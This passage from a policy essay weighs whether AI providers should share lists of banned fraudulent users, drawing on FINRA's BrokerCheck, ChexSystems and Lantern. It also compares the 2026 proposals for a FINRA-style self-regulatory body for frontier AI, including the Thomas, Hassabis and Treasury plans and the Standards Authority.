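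The firms that hired these advisers could easily have known about their records, because anyone can look up a broker for free in FINRA's BrokerCheck database, which lists customer disputes, disciplinary actions and some dismissals. FINRA also publishes its disciplinary decisions separately. These firms tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff as well, and Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't check advisers' records.

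Similarly, telling every AI provider about Halden would help only if the others acted on the warning, and one that wanted his fees could still open an account for him. FINRA solves this for the worst offenders by barring them from working for any member firm. AI has no equivalent, since each provider's ban is more like a dismissal by a single firm.

The comparison understates how hard it is to track banned AI users. A broker registers under a legal name and keeps the same registration number for life, whereas Halden can return as a new company with a new card. Advisers also accept public records as a condition of their profession, but a public list of banned chatbot users would expose private people, some of them innocent or ill. Any shared record for AI would therefore have to be confidential, so it would not put public pressure on employers as BrokerCheck does.

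Brokers can ask arbitrators to remove a customer dispute from their record in FINRA's database. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob's 2021 study of several thousand such requests found that brokers who had obtained a deletion were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The process evidently cleared many brokers it should not have. An AI register would need a way to remove mistakes without letting repeat offenders erase their records.

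### What providers tell each other

Providers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI companies fund. Its three mandates are information sharing, best practices, and research. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. This information is mostly about methods of attack, and the Forum does not describe any exchange of lists of banned customers.

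The closest thing to such an exchange deals with theft from the providers themselves. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of mass copying of their models, but were holding back because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate against copiers, but they have much less reason to cooperate against Halden, whose victims are not their customers.

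Providers also work one-to-one with companies that see a different part of a crime. In August 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, and OpenAI acted together against a scam centre in Cambodia. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write the opening message and then moved their targets to messaging apps. Each company could see only part of the fraud, OpenAI the drafting and Meta the recipients.

A provider could begin by sharing the wording of Halden's messages, which would identify the fraud without naming anyone. Other providers could then search their own logs for similar text. Next, it could share a scrambled version of his card number, which another provider could compare with the cards it has on file but could not read. Sharing email addresses and company names would be more intrusive, and sharing conversations much more so. Since 2023, several social media platforms have used a programme called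 Lantern to share email addresses, usernames and other signals linked to child sexual exploitation. A platform that receives a signal has to investigate and apply its own rules, but is not obliged to ban anyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that providers ban 100 fraudsters. Thirty give up, 50 move to a rival and 20 switch to an open-weight model, so 70 carry on. A shared warning then lets the rivals stop 30 of the 50. If half of those 30 switch to an open-weight model, 55 fraudsters are still active. Sharing has stopped 15 people, though the providers would count 30. Sharing may still be worthwhile, especially if the open-weight model does the job less well or takes some skill to install.

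### Antitrust, privacy and blacklists

Competitors that agree not to serve somebody risk the kind of antitrust lawsuit that Harold Silver won against the New York Stock Exchange. A provider could also abuse a shared list by reporting a customer for misuse when the real reason is that the customer is building a competing model or owes it money. The Lantern rule, under which each company decides for itself whether to act, lowers this risk a good deal. A law could lower it further, and banks have had such a law since 2001. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from being sued for telling each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, if they register with FinCEN and use the information for little else.

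Where the US Stored Communications Act applies, a provider may give other companies account records, such as a name or a payment detail, but generally not the contents of customers' messages. Exceptions include disclosures to protect the provider's own rights or property. European data protection law is stricter and requires a legal basis for sharing either. These rules favor sharing account details over messages, as the Halden example does, since a payment detail is enough to connect two accounts without anybody else reading what he wrote.

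The hardest problem with a shared list is its effect on people who were wrongly banned. Suppose five providers exchange 100,000 bans, of which 1 percent are wrongful. Without the list, 1,000 innocent people each lose one service and can still use the other four. If every provider copies the bans, the same 1,000 people lose all five. Most arguments for letting a private company impose quick bans assume that banned users can go to a competitor, and a shared list undermines that assumption.

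American banks have shared records of problem customers for decades. A company called ChexSystems keeps records of accounts that banks closed for fraud or unpaid debts, normally for five years. Because US law treats it as a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, people can see and dispute their files, and a bank that refuses someone because of their file must tell them where the information came from. A register of users banned by AI providers should give people the same rights. It should also record only bans that a person has reviewed, and delete an entry everywhere when the original provider reverses the ban. A provider might need to delay notice to users who are planning violence, as with an emergency suspension.

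A company could hardly run such a list fairly on its own, and a group of companies running one would obviously arouse suspicion. That is one reason to consider an industry-wide body under public supervision. Several people proposed one in 2026, though mostly for other purposes.

### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, published his proposal on 29 April. He wanted Congress to require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending, perhaps a dozen firms, to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO) funded by their fees. The Frontier Model Forum would serve as the SRO, overseen by a new federal agency. It could suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, bar the company from operating.

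*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI regulation in June. Only Google's adopted FINRA's structure, under the name "FARO". Its rules would cover both foreign and American models, and in the long run each country would test its own companies' models and accept the other countries' test results.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, drew more attention with a personal essay in mid-July. He proposed a US-led standards body that would test the most powerful models before release. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body would also slow the industry down if necessary. The federal government would oversee it, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. Industry would supply most of the money, because the body would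 have to hire top researchers and buy a great deal of computing power. Its experts would work with public agencies and national laboratories to design tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. Hassabis told the news site Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

Days later, on 17 July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal, which reprinted the story, links the plan to complaints about improvised government action. In June the US had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and the company had temporarily switched them off. The plan would have let Wall Street firms and AI companies set safety standards jointly. Nobody had settled who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

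On 30 July Thomas revised his design. The later version would cover developers of any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a level only a handful of models had reached. He replaced the single board seat for each company with elected industry seats and added a majority of independent governors. The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power.

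White House officials told Trump and the main AI companies about a FINRA-style plan in mid-August. The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been discussing a standards body among themselves, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea. By late September they were planning to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

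The proposed industry-wide body has the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them. The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 5 December 2026, no launch is known, and most of the detail still comes from anonymous sources.

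| Proposal | Members | Funding | Supervisor | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas, April | Largest developers, perhaps a dozen | Members' fees | New federal agency | Binding rules, fines, suspending models |
| Google, June | Frontier developers; rules also cover foreign models | Industry, if it follows FINRA | Federal, if it follows FINRA | Standards for models |
| Hassabis, July | Frontier developers | Mostly industry | Federal government | Tests before release |
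| Treasury-backed plan, July | Leading AI companies | Undecided | SEC | Vetting models; details undecided |
| Thomas, revised, July | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Levy on compute providers | Body built from CAISI | As in April, with audits after release |
| Standards Authority, September | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Not announced | None | Standards and certification; no sanctions announced |

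In October Microsoft's president also put forward his company's proposals for safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a proposal made on 1 December by an existing SRO. Its rules would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. This has the advantage of using an existing process, since exchanges regularly file rules with the SEC. Its reach is less certain, because a company that dislikes one exchange's listing rules can list on another.

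### Which of them would police misuse

None of these bodies would investigate Halden, because their main job would be to test models. A model that passes every test can still write a convincing fake message from a bank.

The revised Thomas plan comes closest to auditing how providers police their users. Its examiners would audit developers throughout a model's life, including how they monitor it after release. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also describes the general "FINRA for AI" idea as covering monitoring after release. Examiners with that remit could reasonably ask how a provider detects misuse. But the board's rules would address only catastrophic risk, so they would cover a customer seeking help with a biological weapon but not one seeking help with bank fraud. Thomas also concedes that enforcement is the least developed part of all the proposals.

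Thomas's proposed rules on foreign models would close some of the seemingly legitimate routes open to banned users. Cloud companies and API resellers could not offer a foreign closed model unless the SRO had certified the version they sold. The supervisor would keep a register of approved open-weight models, and a business that ran one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas accepts that the rules would not stop a determined individual, who could download a model without telling anyone. He expects them to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

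Frazier's Cato Institute proposal would put separate private bodies under existing agencies, and it could be extended to fraud by adding one under FinCEN. It would suit Halden better than a body of AI testers. But a provider's misuse team would then answer to several bodies, each with its own forms.

An industry-wide body with the right remit could do several things that a single provider cannot. It could detect a fraudster who spreads his work over five providers to stay under each one's threshold, much as FINRA monitors trading across many exchanges. It could also require members to count bans in the same way, so that outsiders could compare their figures, and spread the cost of outside appeal reviewers across members.

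An industry-wide body might also change providers' incentives. Thomas argues that a company that invests in safety when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage, and that rules for all companies remove that disadvantage. The same reasoning applies to the fraudster in the earlier example, who also ran a business worth $500,000 a year to his provider. He would have less to gain by threatening to leave if every provider had to investigate him. But if only the largest developers were members, he could go to a reseller outside the body.

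The membership rules in these proposals therefore suit a body that tests models better than one that polices misuse. A threshold of 10^26 operations covers companies that train very large models. Fraudsters look for companies that sell access with few questions asked, including resellers, hosts of open-weight models and smaller developers that have trained nothing near that size. A body for policing misuse would have to admit, or at least bind, anyone who sells model access to the public above some modest volume. It would cover many more firms, perhaps hundreds, which would make it a little more like FINRA.

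### A handful of members

FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, so no single one can shut it down by refusing to pay, even though large firms pay far more than the average. An AI body with 200 engineers, each paid the $1 million a year that Thomas gives as a benchmark, would spend $200 million a year on salaries. If five members split that equally, each would pay $40 million. In a voluntary body, any one of them could threaten to leave and withdraw the funding for 40 engineers.

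Thomas proposes the levy on compute providers partly for this reason. The levy helps, but some of the largest compute providers are Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models or hold stakes in companies that do. They would pass the cost on to customers but still make the payments themselves. A levy set by statute, with upper and lower limits as he suggests, would leave them little room to bargain over the amount.

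A small body also has trouble finding neutral judges. If one of five members is accused, everyone with current industry experience works for the accused or for one of four rivals. Rivals on an AI panel could be harsh, as the NASD's dealers were towards the small firms that traded against them, or they could be lenient. Thomas expects members to want their competitors scrutinised, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. That is plausible for a single dispute, but over years, five companies that meet every month may find it more comfortable not to complain about each other. The Nasdaq dealers, who were far more numerous, kept up a convention on quotes with little more than telephone calls.

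Under his proposal, a candidate for independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. He also allows that each founding company may need its own seat at first. If there were five founders, any three could block every independent candidate they disliked, and three companies are already planning a body together. The rule is meant to produce governors whom both sides respect. It might do so with a large membership, but with five members I would expect it to produce governors whom nobody sees as a threat.

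A small membership also has advantages. Thomas points out that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers, where Madoff's fraud went undetected for years. He also doubts that the founders could use the rules to keep out newcomers, since anyone who can afford billions of dollars of computing can afford compliance. That argument works for developers of the largest models, but not for a small reseller that has to staff a fraud team.

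Whoever sets the threshold for joining decides who pays and who votes. A Washington Examiner contributor who supports an industry-wide body would keep that decision away from its members, and Thomas would give it to the supervisor. The Standards Authority has no supervisor, so its founders would decide. FINRA's request for an industry majority on its board suggests that even a large body with a strong regulator above it tends to move towards control by its members.

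### Supporters and opponents

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan in July. But in August David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, backed a different scheme, a voluntary rating system like the film industry's. *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese account of the dispute by 张, reports that Sacks compared a FINRA-style body to a vehicle licensing office where models would wait for approval.

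Reports of Meta's opposition differ. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, wrote that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Trump phoned Zuckerberg in August and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan, but argued that the people he appointed should share his light-touch approach. Such a request could matter as much as opposing the plan, since a regulator's staff decide how thoroughly it investigates. Zuckerberg had also argued in public that delaying a model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China. This objection has little force against misuse enforcement, which happens after a model is released and so does not delay it.

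Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says "the dispute is over who writes them". A shared list of banned customers would strengthen his complaint, because the companies that founded it could decide which others received the warnings.

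Other critics think the industry should not police itself at all. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, also criticised it. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, noted that the White House was choosing between a FINRA-style body and film-style ratings, both of which the companies would run. She describes a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after the industry has spoken to officials. The Standards Authority fits this pattern, except that the companies had first asked for federal oversight, and it was the administration that failed to agree.

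The Washington Examiner's contributor suggests that Congress create a compulsory body for only five years and then have to vote again, which would limit the damage if the body turns out badly. An expiry date gives legislators a reason to look at the evidence, but the body's members could also just wait for it to expire.

A public regulator would avoid the small-membership problem. In September 2024, the Australian government consulted on compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, and one of its three options was a new AI law enforced by an independent regulator. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators instead.

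Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a public agency everything he wants from a self-regulatory organization, including industry funding, faster rule-making and exemptions from government pay scales. He thinks it never will, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Pay is a fair concern when hiring people to test new models, but it matters much less when hiring people to investigate misuse, because governments already employ fraud and money-laundering investigators at ordinary salaries.
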